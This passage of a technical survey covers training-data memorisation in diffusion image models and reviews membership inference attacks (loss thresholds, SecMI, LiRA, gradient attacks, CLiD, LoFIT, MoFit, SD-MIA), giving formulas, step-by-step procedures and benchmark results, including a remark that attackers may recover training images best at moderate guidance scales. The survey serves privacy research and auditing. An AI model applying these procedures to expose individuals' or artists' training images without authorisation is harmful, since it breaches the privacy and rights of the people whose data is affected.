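Kaiser and Kollmann attribute the shrinking gap to overcorrection. Strong guidance exaggerates every small difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, including differences unrelated to the training images, and the reconstructions get worse. The gap is measured relative to the error on training images, so it can shrink simply because that error grows. If the errors are 0.010 on training images and 0.013 on held-out ones, the gap is 0.3. If strong guidance adds 0.020 to both, the errors become 0.030 and 0.033, and the gap falls to 0.1, even though the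 absolute difference is still 0.003 and the model's weights have not changed.

The second study, *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, measured memorisation in finished objects. Pu and colleagues generated shapes from training captions at guidance scales s = 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and computed their memorisation score at each scale. Memorisation was low at s = 0 and s = 1, peaked at s = 3, where the generated shapes were closest to the training set, and fell at higher scales. A larger text-conditional model with 1.5 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

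One prompt was the caption of a training object, a table lamp with a conical shade and a cylindrical base. Pu and colleagues recorded the nearest training object at each guidance scale.

| s | Nearest training object | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cartoonish machine gun | 5,748 |
| 1 | A vase | 3,482 |
| 3 | The lamp with that caption | 1,076 |
| 5 | A slender cylinder with a circular base | 4,202 |
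| 7 | A slender cylinder with a circular base | 4,134 |
| 10 | Another table lamp with a shade | 2,610 |

At s = 0 the model ignored the prompt, and at s = 1 it followed it only loosely. At s = 3 it nearly reproduced the lamp. At higher scales it exaggerated one part of the description, such as the base or the shade, and its output looked less like the training object. The researchers picked this prompt because copying peaked at 3, so it illustrates the pattern but is not independent evidence for it.

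The low scores at s = 0 and s = 1 should also be read with some caution, because shape quality was poor at both settings. A badly formed shape is far from every training object, whether or not the model has memorised any. Pu and colleagues recommend comparing memorisation scores only between models of similar quality.

The final sampling step offers another explanation for the fall at high scales. The output is the last guided prediction, and *How Diffusion Models Memorize* writes its distance from the memorised picture x* as

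x_0 − x* = (D_cap − x*) + (s − 1) · (D_cap − D_empty)

Suppose the captioned prediction is exactly 1, the memorised value, and the empty-prompt prediction is 0.98. At s = 3 the output is 1.04, nearly a copy. At s = 10 it is 1.18, which is noticeably off. Strong guidance magnifies any remaining difference between the two predictions.

If the two predictions agree by the end of sampling, the second term disappears and the output is a copy at any scale. This probably explains why Stable Diffusion still reproduces its most strongly memorised pictures at s = 7.5, well above the peak in the 3D study. Weakly memorised pictures would be more sensitive to the scale, because the empty-prompt prediction may never match the captioned one.

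An attacker who can choose the guidance scale may therefore recover training images better at a setting below the maximum. The peak for Stable Diffusion itself could be quite different from 3. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* generated all its images at 7.5, and Joo and colleagues ran their benchmark at 7.

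## Membership attacks that look only at the image

Most membership attacks score a candidate image by how accurately the model denoises it. The score does not compare captions, so the same attack applies to both text-conditioned and unconditional models. A text-to-image model still needs a caption as input, so the attacker supplies the true one, a machine-written one or an empty one.

### The loss, and the noise level at which to measure it

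The simplest score is the denoising loss at one chosen timestep:

score = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The attacker calls the image a member if the score is below a threshold. Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, and Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, were among the first to try this on diffusion models.

The success of these attacks depends heavily on the timestep t. At very low t the network receives an almost clean picture and predicts the noise well for any image, and at very high t it predicts badly for every image. Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, found that their membership attacks on CIFAR-10 models worked best with t between 50 and 300. In the linear noise schedule that many small models use, x_t at t = 100 is about 0.95 times the picture plus 0.32 times the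 noise, so a person could still recognise the picture.

Hu and Pang found a usable signal over a wider range, roughly the first two-thirds of the noise levels. At t = 600, where a person sees nothing meaningful, their attack identified 2.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 230 times the rate expected from guessing. Their models may have overfitted more than most. Duan and colleagues point out that several early studies, including Hu and Pang's, trained on very few images.

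The main weakness of the loss is that it also depends on how easy a picture is to denoise. A plain blue sky outside the training set can have a lower loss than a crowded street inside it. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, found that the losses of members and non-members on CIFAR-10 overlapped by 45% even at the noise level that separated them best.

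### SecMI and PIA

The loss also changes with each random draw of ε. SecMI, the attack by Duan and colleagues, avoids this by using the network's own predictions in place of random noise:

1. Start from the clean image and run the deterministic sampler in reverse, from picture to noise, up to timestep t. Call the result x̃_t.
2. Take one more step to t + 1, then one step back to t.
3. Compute the squared distance between the end point and x̃_t. A small distance suggests a member.

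The procedure takes 12 queries at t = 100, and it works about equally well for any t from 50 to 150.

For each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL10-U, a set of unlabelled photographs), Duan and colleagues trained an unconditional model on a random half of the training images. SecMI averaged 81.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and an AUC of 0.881. At 1% FPR it identified only 9% to 13% of members. A version that replaces the threshold with a small neural network averaged 88.9% accuracy and identified 27% to 38%, but it needs a sample of known members for training.

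PIA, which Mei and colleagues used to steer extraction, needs only two queries. The attacker first asks for the noise in the clean image, then mixes that prediction into the image and checks whether the network recovers it:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_0, 0)

score = ‖ε̂ − ε_θ(√a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε̂, t)‖

Both attacks reduce the randomness in the score, but neither corrects for how hard the picture is.

### Judging each image against its own expected loss

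Carlini and colleagues corrected for difficulty by estimating what each image's loss would be if the model had trained on it and if it had not. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses shadow models, which are extra models that the attacker trains on known data:

1. Train the shadow models on random halves of the dataset, so that some have trained on the candidate and others have not.
2. Measure the candidate's loss under each model and fit one bell curve to the "in" losses and another to the "out" losses.
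3. Measure the candidate's loss ℓ under the target model and divide the two curves' heights at that point.

score = N(ℓ; μ_in, s_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, s_out²)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group of losses. Suppose a difficult picture has an average loss of 0.030 under models trained on it and 0.040 under models not trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in both cases. A loss of 0.032 gives a ratio of about 3.3 in favour of membership, although a fixed threshold suited to easier pictures would classify the picture as a non-member.

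LiRA identified just over 70% of members at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), using 16 models each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Averaging the loss over several noise draws and mirrored copies of each image raised the share of members identified at 0.1% FPR from 7% to 44%. These models received class labels, unlike the unconditional models in the same paper's extraction experiments.

LiRA identified far more members when the model was trained for longer. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 5% of members after 5 million image presentations (200 passes over the 25,000 images) and 99% after 102 million (about 4,080 passes).

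LiRA is too expensive to be practical against large models because it would require many training runs. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) put the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at about $600,000.

Joseph and Hoshen found a cheaper correction that uses only the target model. Difficulty tends to raise an image's loss at all noise levels, while membership lowers it mostly in one range. Their Temporal Self-Calibration (TSC) therefore compares the logarithm of the loss at a middle noise level with its average at a higher and a lower one:

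score = log L_mid − ½ · (log L_high + log L_low)

For example, an easy non-member with losses of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040 from the highest noise level to the lowest scores 0. A difficult member with losses of 0.030, 0.048 and 0.120 scores log(0.048/0.060), or −0.22. TSC ranks these two correctly, unlike the plain loss.

For small models, the middle noise level is a_t ≈ 0.68, which is noisier than the level where Duan and colleagues measured but still within the range that worked best for Carlini and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, TSC identified 62.3% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 25.8% for PIA in the same test.

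### Using the gradients

A white-box attacker can use gradients as well as the loss. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, start from the gradient of the loss:

∇_θ L = 2 · (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)ᵀ · ∇_θ ε_θ(x_t, t)

The gradient of the loss combines the prediction error with how the prediction responds to each weight. Two images with the same loss can therefore have different gradients, so gradients give the attack more information than the loss alone.

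A full gradient has one number per weight, over 100 million for these models, so the attack condenses it:

1. Add noise to the candidate at ten evenly spaced timesteps and average the ten losses.
2. Compute the gradient of the average and keep one number per layer, the squared length of that layer's gradient.
3. Train a classifier on these short lists from shadow models, whose members the attacker knows, and apply it to the target model.

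This version is called GSA1. A slower version, GSA2, computes a gradient at every timestep and averages the results. Pang and colleagues tested both versions on unconditional models and on an open-source implementation of Imagen, which they trained from scratch on captioned photographs from MS COCO. Their attacker knows the captions. The last three rows give the TPR at 1% FPR.

| | CIFAR-10, unconditional | ImageNet, unconditional | MS COCO, Imagen |
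|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 8,000 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Passes over the data | 400 | 400 | 1,280 |
| Classifier trained on losses | 14.6% | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| GSA1 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| GSA2 | 97.9% | 96.4% | 99.8% |

Gradients exposed nearly every member in all three models, so training with captions did not protect the images. The results are weak evidence of which kind of model leaks more, because Imagen was trained on nearly four times as many images as the others, for three times as many passes. In a separate test on an Imagen model, GSA2 reached 60.7% accuracy after 200,000 training steps (about 430 passes) and 84.9% after 400,000. Almost all members of the unconditional models were exposed after 400 passes, but those models had much smaller training sets.

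### Reconstruction accuracy and crowding

*DIME*, by Do and Alabi (2026), derives a score from the best possible denoiser, which predicts a weighted average of the training images. Let Y be a training image drawn at random with those weights and scaled by √a_t. For a candidate x*, Do and Alabi split the average squared distance into two parts:

E ‖Y − √a_t · x*‖² = ‖E[Y] − √a_t · x*‖² + (spread of Y around E[Y])

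The first part measures how far the average lands from the candidate. The second measures how widely the training images behind that average are scattered. If the training images are at −1 and +1, a candidate at 0 is reconstructed perfectly because the average of the two is 0, even though it is not in the training set. The second part distinguishes it from a member, because at low noise the spread is close to 1 for this candidate, while both parts are close to 0 for the member at +1.

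The attacker can't see the training images, but can estimate both parts from noise predictions. DIME queries the network once at g = √a_t · x* and then at q points around it:

g_k = g + γ · √(1 − a_t) · z_k

Each entry of z_k is +1 or −1 at random, and γ sets the size of the nudge. The two estimates and the final score are

B = average of ‖ε_θ(g_k, t)‖

V = average of z_k · (ε_θ(g_k, t) − ε_θ(g, t)) / (γ · √(1 − a_t))

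score = cos φ · B² + sin φ · V

The best denoiser's prediction at g is proportional to g − E[Y], so B reflects reconstruction accuracy. V measures how quickly the prediction changes around the candidate, and V decreases as crowding increases. The attacker chooses t, γ and the weighting angle φ using other images whose membership is known.

Do and Alabi tested DIME on four unconditional models, trained on 25,000 images for each CIFAR set, 30,000 faces from CelebA, and 10,000 images from STL10-U. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR.

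| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | STL10-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 5.7% | 52.1% |
| PIA | 2 | 14.2% | 15.3% | 9.8% | 70.5% |
| SecMI | about 12 | 10.5% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 57.8% |
| DIME | 2 | 30.9% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 86.2% |
| DIME | 31 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 18.8% | 98.0% |

With two queries, DIME already beat SecMI on all four datasets. TSC's 62.3% on CIFAR-10 is higher than DIME's best result, but Joseph and Hoshen did not include DIME in their comparison. Their PIA baseline also did much better than the one in this table, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

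Do and Alabi also attacked a much larger class-conditional ImageNet model, where DIME identified 15.3% of members at 1% FPR. They took members from ImageNet and non-members from ImageNetV2, which was collected separately, so differences between the two datasets may explain part of that result.

### Matched non-members for Stable Diffusion

Testing an attack on the original Stable Diffusion is harder, because its developers kept no test set. Duan and colleagues took 2,500 members from LAION and 2,500 non-members from COCO. SecMI had an AUC of 0.70 on version 1.5 and identified 18.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

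To keep attacks from succeeding merely by recognising which collection an image came from, Dubiński and colleagues built LAION-MI, a dataset whose members and non-members resemble each other. The members come from the LAION subset used to train Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the non-members come from a part of LAION with captions in other languages, which LAION's creators had machine-translated into English.

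This choice caused two problems. Many pictures appear in both parts, so the researchers searched LAION for close matches to each candidate non-member and discarded about 75% of the candidates. The translated captions also read differently, and a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart with 90% accuracy. The researchers trained such classifiers in three rounds and kept only members that were misclassified as non-members, after which a new classifier did little better than chance.

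On LAION-MI, thresholding the loss at t = 100 caught 1.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best attack tested caught 2.5%. Random guessing would catch 1%. On the same model fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures, the loss attack caught 80.9% and the best attack 99.5%.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, repeated the SecMI attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with members and non-members from the same two LAION sources. The attack identified 2.5% of members, compared with 18.6% in Duan and colleagues' test, which used members from LAION and non-members from COCO. This suggests that most of the earlier success came from differences between the two datasets.

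Duan and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made less than one full pass over this LAION subset. Some of the "members" may therefore never have been used in training, which would make the attacks look weaker.

### Why unconditional models look more exposed

Attacks catch half or more of the members of some small unconditional models but almost none of Stable Diffusion's. The Pokémon experiment contradicts the explanation that text protects training images. The model received captions both before and after fine-tuning, yet the same loss attack caught 1.9% of members before and 80.9% after.

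Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 in two ways to test how much of the difference comes from training. Their "over-training" setting follows earlier studies, with 15,000 steps on 416 Pokémon pictures and 150,000 steps on 2,500 pictures each from COCO and Flickr. Their realistic setting uses about 20 steps per image, as in a widely used training script, and adds random crops and mirror flips.

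They also ran the shorter COCO training without crops and flips, which separates the effect of augmentation from that of training length. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for the COCO models, with the AUC in brackets. PFAMI compares the model's response to an image with its response to slightly altered versions.

| Attack | 60 steps per image, no augmentation | 20 steps per image, no augmentation | 20 steps per image, with augmentation |
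|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 32.3% (0.900) | 7.7% (0.727) | 1.9% (0.619) |
| PIA | 5.1% (0.751) | 2.0% (0.593) | 1.8% (0.555) |
| SecMI | 50.6% (0.908) | 13.7% (0.811) | 3.9% (0.654) |
| PFAMI | 78.0% (0.986) | 18.4% (0.871) | 2.7% (0.604) |

Cutting the steps to a third reduced the TPR of the loss, SecMI and PFAMI attacks by about three quarters, and augmentation removed most of the rest. Augmentation has a similar effect on models without text conditioning. Pang and colleagues found that, on an unconditional CIFAR-10 model, mirror flips alone cut the accuracy of their loss-based attack from 83% to 52% and that of GSA1 from 99% to 79%.

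Dataset size seems to matter less when the number of steps per image stays the same. In the realistic setting, Zhai and colleagues used 416 Pokémon pictures, 2,500 from COCO and 10,000 from Flickr, all at about 20 steps per image. As the dataset grew, the loss attack's AUC fell from 0.660 to 0.619 to 0.566, while SecMI's fell only from 0.656 to 0.654 to 0.639. The three collections also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it suggests that images in a large dataset are better protected mainly because the model trains on each one only a few times. Stable Diffusion is an extreme case, trained on hundreds of millions of images with perhaps one pass over them, whereas the CIFAR-10 models on which LiRA succeeded almost completely were trained for thousands of passes.

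Unconditional models also vary widely in how vulnerable they are to membership attacks. On STL10-U, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.98 against Do and Alabi's model but only 0.64 against Joseph and Hoshen's.

A low score may also mean that the attack is weak. Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned Stable Diffusion under realistic conditions and attacked it without captions, subtracting the original model's log-loss on each image from the fine-tuned model's. The two losses had a correlation of 0.989, so nearly all the variation came from the difficulty of the images, and subtraction removed it. With two queries per image, the attack identified 96.6% of members on COCO and 90.6% on Pokémon.

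Realistic fine-tuning therefore leaves a clear trace of nearly every image, even though the attacks in Zhai and colleagues' table mostly missed it. The subtraction needs a version of the model from before it trained on the images, and outsiders don't have one for Stable Diffusion's original training data. So the LAION-MI results show that current attacks fail there, but the model may still hold traces of its members.

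### Matched models with and without labels

Carlini and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running LiRA on two CIFAR-10 models, one trained with class labels and one without. The two models produced images of similar quality, but the one with labels was slightly more vulnerable. They could not tell whether the labels or the extra layer that processes them caused this. Gu and colleagues' test with one shared label makes the extra layer a less likely cause.

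The comparison may understate the effect of labels. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss at t = 100, where most of the image is still visible through the noise. Kaiser and Kollmann found that finer labels widen the generalisation gap mainly at higher noise levels. Ten class labels are also far less specific than captions.

No published study appears to make the same comparison with captions, by attacking a text-to-image model and a separately trained model that differs only in having no text. The nearest evidence comes from changing the caption given to one model. Duan and colleagues ran SecMI on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on COCO and got an AUC of 0.875 with the true captions, 0.820 with captions written by BLIP and 0.720 with empty ones. On Pokémon pictures, which all have a similar style, removing the captions lowered the AUC only from 0.891 to 0.860. The right caption thus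 makes members easier to recognise, even for an attack not designed to use it.

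## Membership attacks that compare predictions with and without the caption

An attack that scores only the image can easily confuse a training image with one that is easy to denoise. With a text-to-image model, the attacker can take a second measurement using the same noisy image and a different caption. An easy image should be easy to denoise under both captions, so the difference between the two measurements is better evidence of membership than either one alone. Zhai and colleagues built an attack on this comparison, based on a hypothesis about how text-to-image models overfit.

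### The conditional overfitting hypothesis

Conditional overfitting means that a text-to-image model fits the link between its training images and their captions more closely than it fits the images alone. Let q_mem and q_out be the distributions of training and held-out images, p the model's distribution, and D a distance between distributions. The hypothesis is

E_c[D(q_out(x|c), p(x|c)) − D(q_mem(x|c), p(x|c))] ≥ D(q_out(x), p(x)) − D(q_mem(x), p(x))

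The left side is the model's advantage on training images given their captions c, and the right side is its advantage without captions.

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on COCO and generated images from the captions of 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members. They measured the distance between generated and real images with FID, then repeated the test with the captions cut to two thirds of their length, cut to one third, and removed. The gap in FID between members and non-members was largest with the full captions. Shortening the captions changed the members' FID more than the non-members'. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern.

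FID compares whole sets of images, so this result supports the hypothesis on average but gives little evidence about any single image. The right side of the inequality is also approximate, because images generated from an empty caption are used in place of the output of a model without text.

### From the hypothesis to a score

FID needs thousands of images, so it can't score one candidate. Zhai and colleagues therefore switched to the KL divergence, which turns the hypothesis into a statement about average log-likelihoods:

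E_mem[log p(x|c) − log p(x)] ≥ E_out[log p(x|c) − log p(x)] + δ_H

δ_H = H(q_out(x)) + E_c[H(q_mem(x|c))] − H(q_mem(x)) − E_c[H(q_out(x|c))]

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The attack assumes that δ_H is negligible. (With the usual definition of entropy its sign should be reversed, which makes no difference if it is zero.)

The assumption is safe when members and non-members are random halves of one collection and each caption belongs to one image. The quantity H(q(x)) − E_c[H(q(x|c))] is then the logarithm of the number of images, which is nearly the same for both halves. If every caption in one set covered two images, that set's value would fall by log 2 (about 0.69). The assumption is harder to defend in tests on pretrained models, which draw members and non-members from different sources.

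An attacker can't compute log p directly, but the denoising loss gives a bound on it. Replacing each likelihood with its loss gives the conditional likelihood discrepancy, or CLiD:

CLiD = E[‖ε_θ(x_t, t, empty) − ε‖² − ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²]

The score is the loss with the empty prompt minus the loss with the caption. Both losses use the same noise ε, so much of the randomness cancels. If the losses are 0.040 and 0.030, the score is 0.010. A caption that describes the picture should lower the loss even for a non-member, so the attack uses an unusually large score as evidence of membership.

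The full attack averages the gap over the empty prompt and three shortened captions, then adds the captioned loss, weighted by α. It uses three noisy versions of the image near t = 450 and five captions for each, for a total of 15 queries. On a COCO model that Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned for a realistic number of steps, it identified 67.5% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 3.9% for SecMI. The attack identified 43.0% when it used only the empty prompt for comparison.

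### Keeping the direction of the shift and discarding its size

Cha and colleagues found that the loss gap mixes a useful signal with a useless one. Let r be the prediction error under the true caption c_0, and δ the change in the prediction when another caption c replaces it:

r = ε_θ(x_t, t, c_0) − ε

δ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_0)

If c is the empty prompt, δ is the caption shift with its sign reversed. The loss gap is then

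‖r + δ‖² − ‖r‖² = 2⟨r, δ⟩ + ‖δ‖²

The first term measures whether the new caption moves the prediction towards the true noise or away from it. The second term depends only on the size of the move. Their attack, LoFIT (Local Conditional Fit), keeps only the direction:

v = ⟨r, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖

This is half the initial rate at which the loss changes as we move from the true caption's prediction towards the other prediction. A negative value means the loss would fall at first, so the true caption's prediction could be improved.

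If r = (0.3, 0) and δ = (−0.1, 0.2), then ⟨r, δ⟩ = −0.03 and ‖δ‖² = 0.05, so the loss gap is −0.06 + 0.05 = −0.01. The LoFIT response is −0.03 / 0.224, or about −0.13. Doubling δ to (−0.2, 0.4) changes the loss gap to −0.12 + 0.20 = 0.08, which would be evidence of membership under CLiD. The LoFIT response is still about −0.13 because the direction of δ is the same.

Training lowers the error on each training image under its own caption, so members should have less room for improvement and responses closer to zero. LoFIT averages v over many noisy versions of the image and many alternative captions, and a higher average suggests that the image is a member. The alternatives are the empty prompt, captions of other images, and versions of the true caption rewritten by a language model.

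The table gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.4 fine-tuned on 10,000 Flickr30k photographs, and for pretrained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on LAION-MI, the benchmark with matched members and non-members. The methods in the last three rows use the same predictions and differ only in how they compute a score from them.

| Score | Flickr30k: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | LAION-MI: AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
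| Plain loss | 0.524 | 1.3% | 0.527 | 7.2% |
| CLiD, 15 queries | 0.718 | 6.3% | 0.557 | 7.5% |
| Loss gap | 0.813 | 9.2% | 0.549 | 7.6% |
| Size of the shift | 0.503 | 1.2% | 0.480 | 5.3% |
| LoFIT | 0.935 | 45.4% | 0.602 | 10.1% |

Cha and colleagues gave CLiD an advantage here by choosing its weight α with the true membership labels. LoFIT had the advantage of more queries, using 2,064 per image on Flickr30k and 384 on LAION-MI. With both attacks limited to 15 queries on Flickr30k, LoFIT reached an AUC of 0.834 and the best version of CLiD 0.767.

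On Flickr30k, the size of the shift in the prediction identifies members no better than guessing, although Wen and colleagues used nearly the same signal to detect prompts that trigger copies. Both results can hold because prompts that trigger copies shift the prediction unusually far, while an ordinary member's caption shifts it about as far as a non-member's. The member's caption does, however, leave less error that another caption could correct. A model's owner could therefore find no prompts with a large shift, and LoFIT could still identify the model's training images.

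Zhai and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.947 for CLiD on their own Flickr model, far above the 0.718 in the table. They trained for 200,000 steps, while the model in the table was trained for 20,000 steps of 16 images, or 32 passes over the data. When Cha and colleagues continued training to 40,000 steps, a version of LoFIT without the rewritten captions reached an AUC of 0.994 and identified 87.5% of members at 1% FPR. CLiD was still improving at 80,000 steps, while the plain loss attack stayed weak throughout.

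On pretrained Stable Diffusion, the best AUC in the comparison was only 0.602, and it depended on the choice of alternative captions. The empty prompt alone gave 0.606, and adding the rewrites to the mixture lowered it to 0.573. Published AUCs for CLiD on the same model also differ, with 0.678 in Zhai and colleagues' test, 0.557 in the table and 0.519 in a test by Qi and colleagues. All three took members and non-members from LAION, so how each team filtered its images probably matters more than the differences between attacks.

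### When the attacker has the picture but not its caption

An artist who suspects that a model was trained on their painting usually doesn't have the caption that the developers used. They can substitute a machine-written caption, but the attacks then work much less well. On the realistically fine-tuned COCO model, CLiD identified 19.8% of members with BLIP's captions and 67.5% with the true ones. LoFIT's AUC on Flickr30k fell from 0.935 to 0.641 when Cha and colleagues used generated captions, with the empty prompt and other images' captions as alternatives. On LAION-MI, it fell to 0.546.

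An attacker who can edit the encoded caption directly can recover much of the lost performance on Flickr30k. Adding random noise to the vectors of the generated caption and using the results as alternatives raised LoFIT's AUC to 0.842. The same method gave an AUC of only 0.532 on LAION-MI.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *No Caption, No Problem*, measured how a substitute caption changes the loss for members and non-members. On a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures, replacing the true captions with generated ones raised the members' average loss from 0.0253 to 0.0300, while the non-members' loss barely changed, from 0.0433 to 0.0432. A wrong caption raises the loss for members because the model has fitted those images together with their true captions, which it has not done for non-members.

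Their attack, MoFit, looks for a caption that is wrong in the most revealing way:

1. Alter the candidate image until the model's empty-prompt loss on it is very low. The result is a picture that the model denoises unusually well.
2. Start from a generated caption and adjust its encoded vectors until the captioned loss on the altered picture is very low.
3. Give the model the original image with these vectors, and subtract the empty-prompt loss from the captioned loss.

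A high score suggests a member, because the mismatched vectors raise a member's loss more than a non-member's. This is the reverse of CLiD, where a member has an unusually low loss under the true caption. The final score also includes either the empty-prompt loss or CLiD with a generated caption. The table gives the AUC, with the TPR at 1% FPR in brackets.

| Attack | Pokémon | COCO | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
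| CLiD, true caption | 0.992 (90.1%) | 0.903 (68.8%) | 0.951 (77.2%) |
| CLiD, generated caption | 0.834 (19.2%) | 0.865 (50.8%) | 0.852 (40.6%) |
| MoFit | 0.973 (50.5%) | 0.942 (47.0%) | 0.913 (53.2%) |

MoFit recovers most of the AUC that the attacker loses without the true caption, and on COCO its AUC is higher than CLiD's with the true caption. At 1% FPR, it recovers less than half of the loss on Pokémon and Flickr, and on COCO it identifies slightly fewer members than CLiD with a generated caption. Its drawbacks are that it needs gradients from the target model and takes seven to nine minutes per image on a fast graphics card.

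The models in this test had also trained far longer than usual, with 150,000 steps on 2,500 pictures for COCO and Flickr. MoFit's AUC was 0.582 on pretrained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LAION-MI and 0.544 on a Pokémon model fine-tuned with LoRA. On the Pokémon model, CLiD's AUC was 0.521 with the true captions. Jeon and colleagues tested only 100 training pictures from that model, but the result fits Gu and colleagues' finding that small LoRA adapters produce almost no copies.

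### When the attacker sees only finished images

Most commercial services return only an image. Pang and Wang designed an attack on fine-tuned models for this situation. The attacker generates images for a candidate and checks how closely they resemble it. In the stronger versions, the attacker also fine-tunes shadow models on similar data and trains a classifier on their output. Zhai and colleagues object that the attack assumes 100 to 500 passes over the fine-tuning data, more than most people would use.

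Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, strengthened the signal by choosing the starting noise. Stable Diffusion's noise schedule doesn't quite reach pure noise. At the last timestep the input is still

x_T = 0.068 · x_0 + 0.998 · ε

so a faint trace of the picture remains throughout training. The network can learn to use this trace, and the attack tests whether it has:

1. Take the public model from which the target was fine-tuned, and run its deterministic sampler in reverse on the candidate image. This gives a starting noise that contains a trace of the picture.
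2. Give this noise and the caption to the target model and generate an image.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the candidate. A small distance suggests a member.

Lian and colleagues measured the effect of tracing the starting noise with the target model's own reversed sampler. On COCO, images generated from ordinary random noise were at an average normalised distance of 0.403 from members and 0.496 from non-members. With traced noise, the distance fell to 0.247 for members and rose to 0.539 for non-members. On Pokémon pictures, random noise barely separated the two groups (0.384 for members against 0.396 for non-members), while traced noise gave 0.278 against 0.506. Most of the signal therefore comes from the starting noise, and only a small part from the caption.

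The complete attack, which reverses the public model's sampler instead, reached an AUC of 0.905 on fine-tuned models and identified 21.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The attacker must be able to set the starting noise, which common open-source software allows but a service that accepts only a prompt does not.

SD-MIA, an attack by Qi and colleagues, targets pretraining data and needs only prompt access to the model. A language model rewrites the candidate's caption in three ways, by changing the wording, the artistic style, or what the picture shows. The attacker generates ten images from each rewrite and compares each one with the candidate image, using CLIP features of both images and of a machine-written description of each. The score is the average similarity of the best matches minus the same quantity for the original caption. The reasoning is that captions close to a member's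 caption still produce the same picture, whereas a non-member's output drifts as the wording changes.

On Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LAION-MI, SD-MIA had an AUC of 0.659 and identified 13.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Pang and Wang's attack had an AUC of 0.603 in the same test. When Qi and colleagues tested whether a whole set of images was in the training data, SD-MIA had an AUC above 0.95 for sets of 30.

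Part of this success may come from differences between member and non-member images other than membership. Cha and colleagues found that LAION-MI's members match their captions better than its non-members do, and that this similarity alone separates the groups with an AUC of 0.668. When they discarded about a third of the non-members to equalise caption similarity between the groups, SD-MIA's AUC fell from 0.611 to 0.571. The attack also separated the kept non-members from the discarded ones with an AUC of 0.635, although neither set was in the training data. Pooling 30 images would amplify this kind of difference as readily as it amplifies the membership signal.

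Qi and colleagues also tested DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and found that SD-MIA beat the earlier attacks on all three. They counted images from LAION-2B as members and Flickr photographs published since January 2025 as non-members. The non-member labels are reliable if the models predate the photographs, but the member labels are a guess because the companies don't publish their training data.

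### Does the caption increase the leak or only help to find it?

Attacks that use the true caption are clearly stronger, but the experiments don't show that training with captions makes a model leak more. They always compare two predictions from one model, and training affects the two differently.

Cha and colleagues fine-tuned their models without caption dropout, the usual practice of replacing some captions with empty ones, so the models never trained on a member with an empty prompt. Training on a member with its caption still changes the empty-prompt prediction, because both predictions use the same weights, but it probably improves that prediction less than the captioned one. Zhai and colleagues appear to have used the same public training script, so this caveat probably applies to their FID experiment too.

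Invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| | Loss with caption | Loss with empty prompt | CLiD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
| Member, trained without caption dropout | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Member, trained with caption dropout | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

Both members have the same loss under the caption, but the member trained with dropout has the lower loss under the empty prompt, so that model fits the picture better overall. That member's CLiD gap is still the same as a non-member's. A large gap can mean that the model has learned little about the picture without its caption, so the gap does not measure how much the model has learned in total.

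Caption dropout can't account for the whole signal, however. On Flickr30k, LoFIT reached an AUC of 0.900 with only the empty prompt as the alternative, but it also reached 0.880 with a rewritten caption and 0.836 with another image's caption. Dropout would have trained the model on the empty prompt but not on the other two. The empty prompt was also the best single alternative on pretrained Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose developers did drop some captions. The model rarely or never trained on the picture with any of these alternatives. Repeating the experiment with several captions per picture would show how much the signal depends on always training with the same one.

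Attackers can also detect members without their captions. Jeon and colleagues found that members tend to have a lower empty-prompt loss than non-members, which they attribute to caption dropout. Joseph and Hoshen's attack subtracts the loss of the model from before fine-tuning. Without captions, it found nearly every member of a realistically fine-tuned COCO model, more than CLiD found with the true captions in a similar setting. The two models weren't identical, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks, but they suggest that much of the caption's value to an attacker comes from correcting for how hard the picture is to denoise, which an attacker can also do with an earlier copy of the model.

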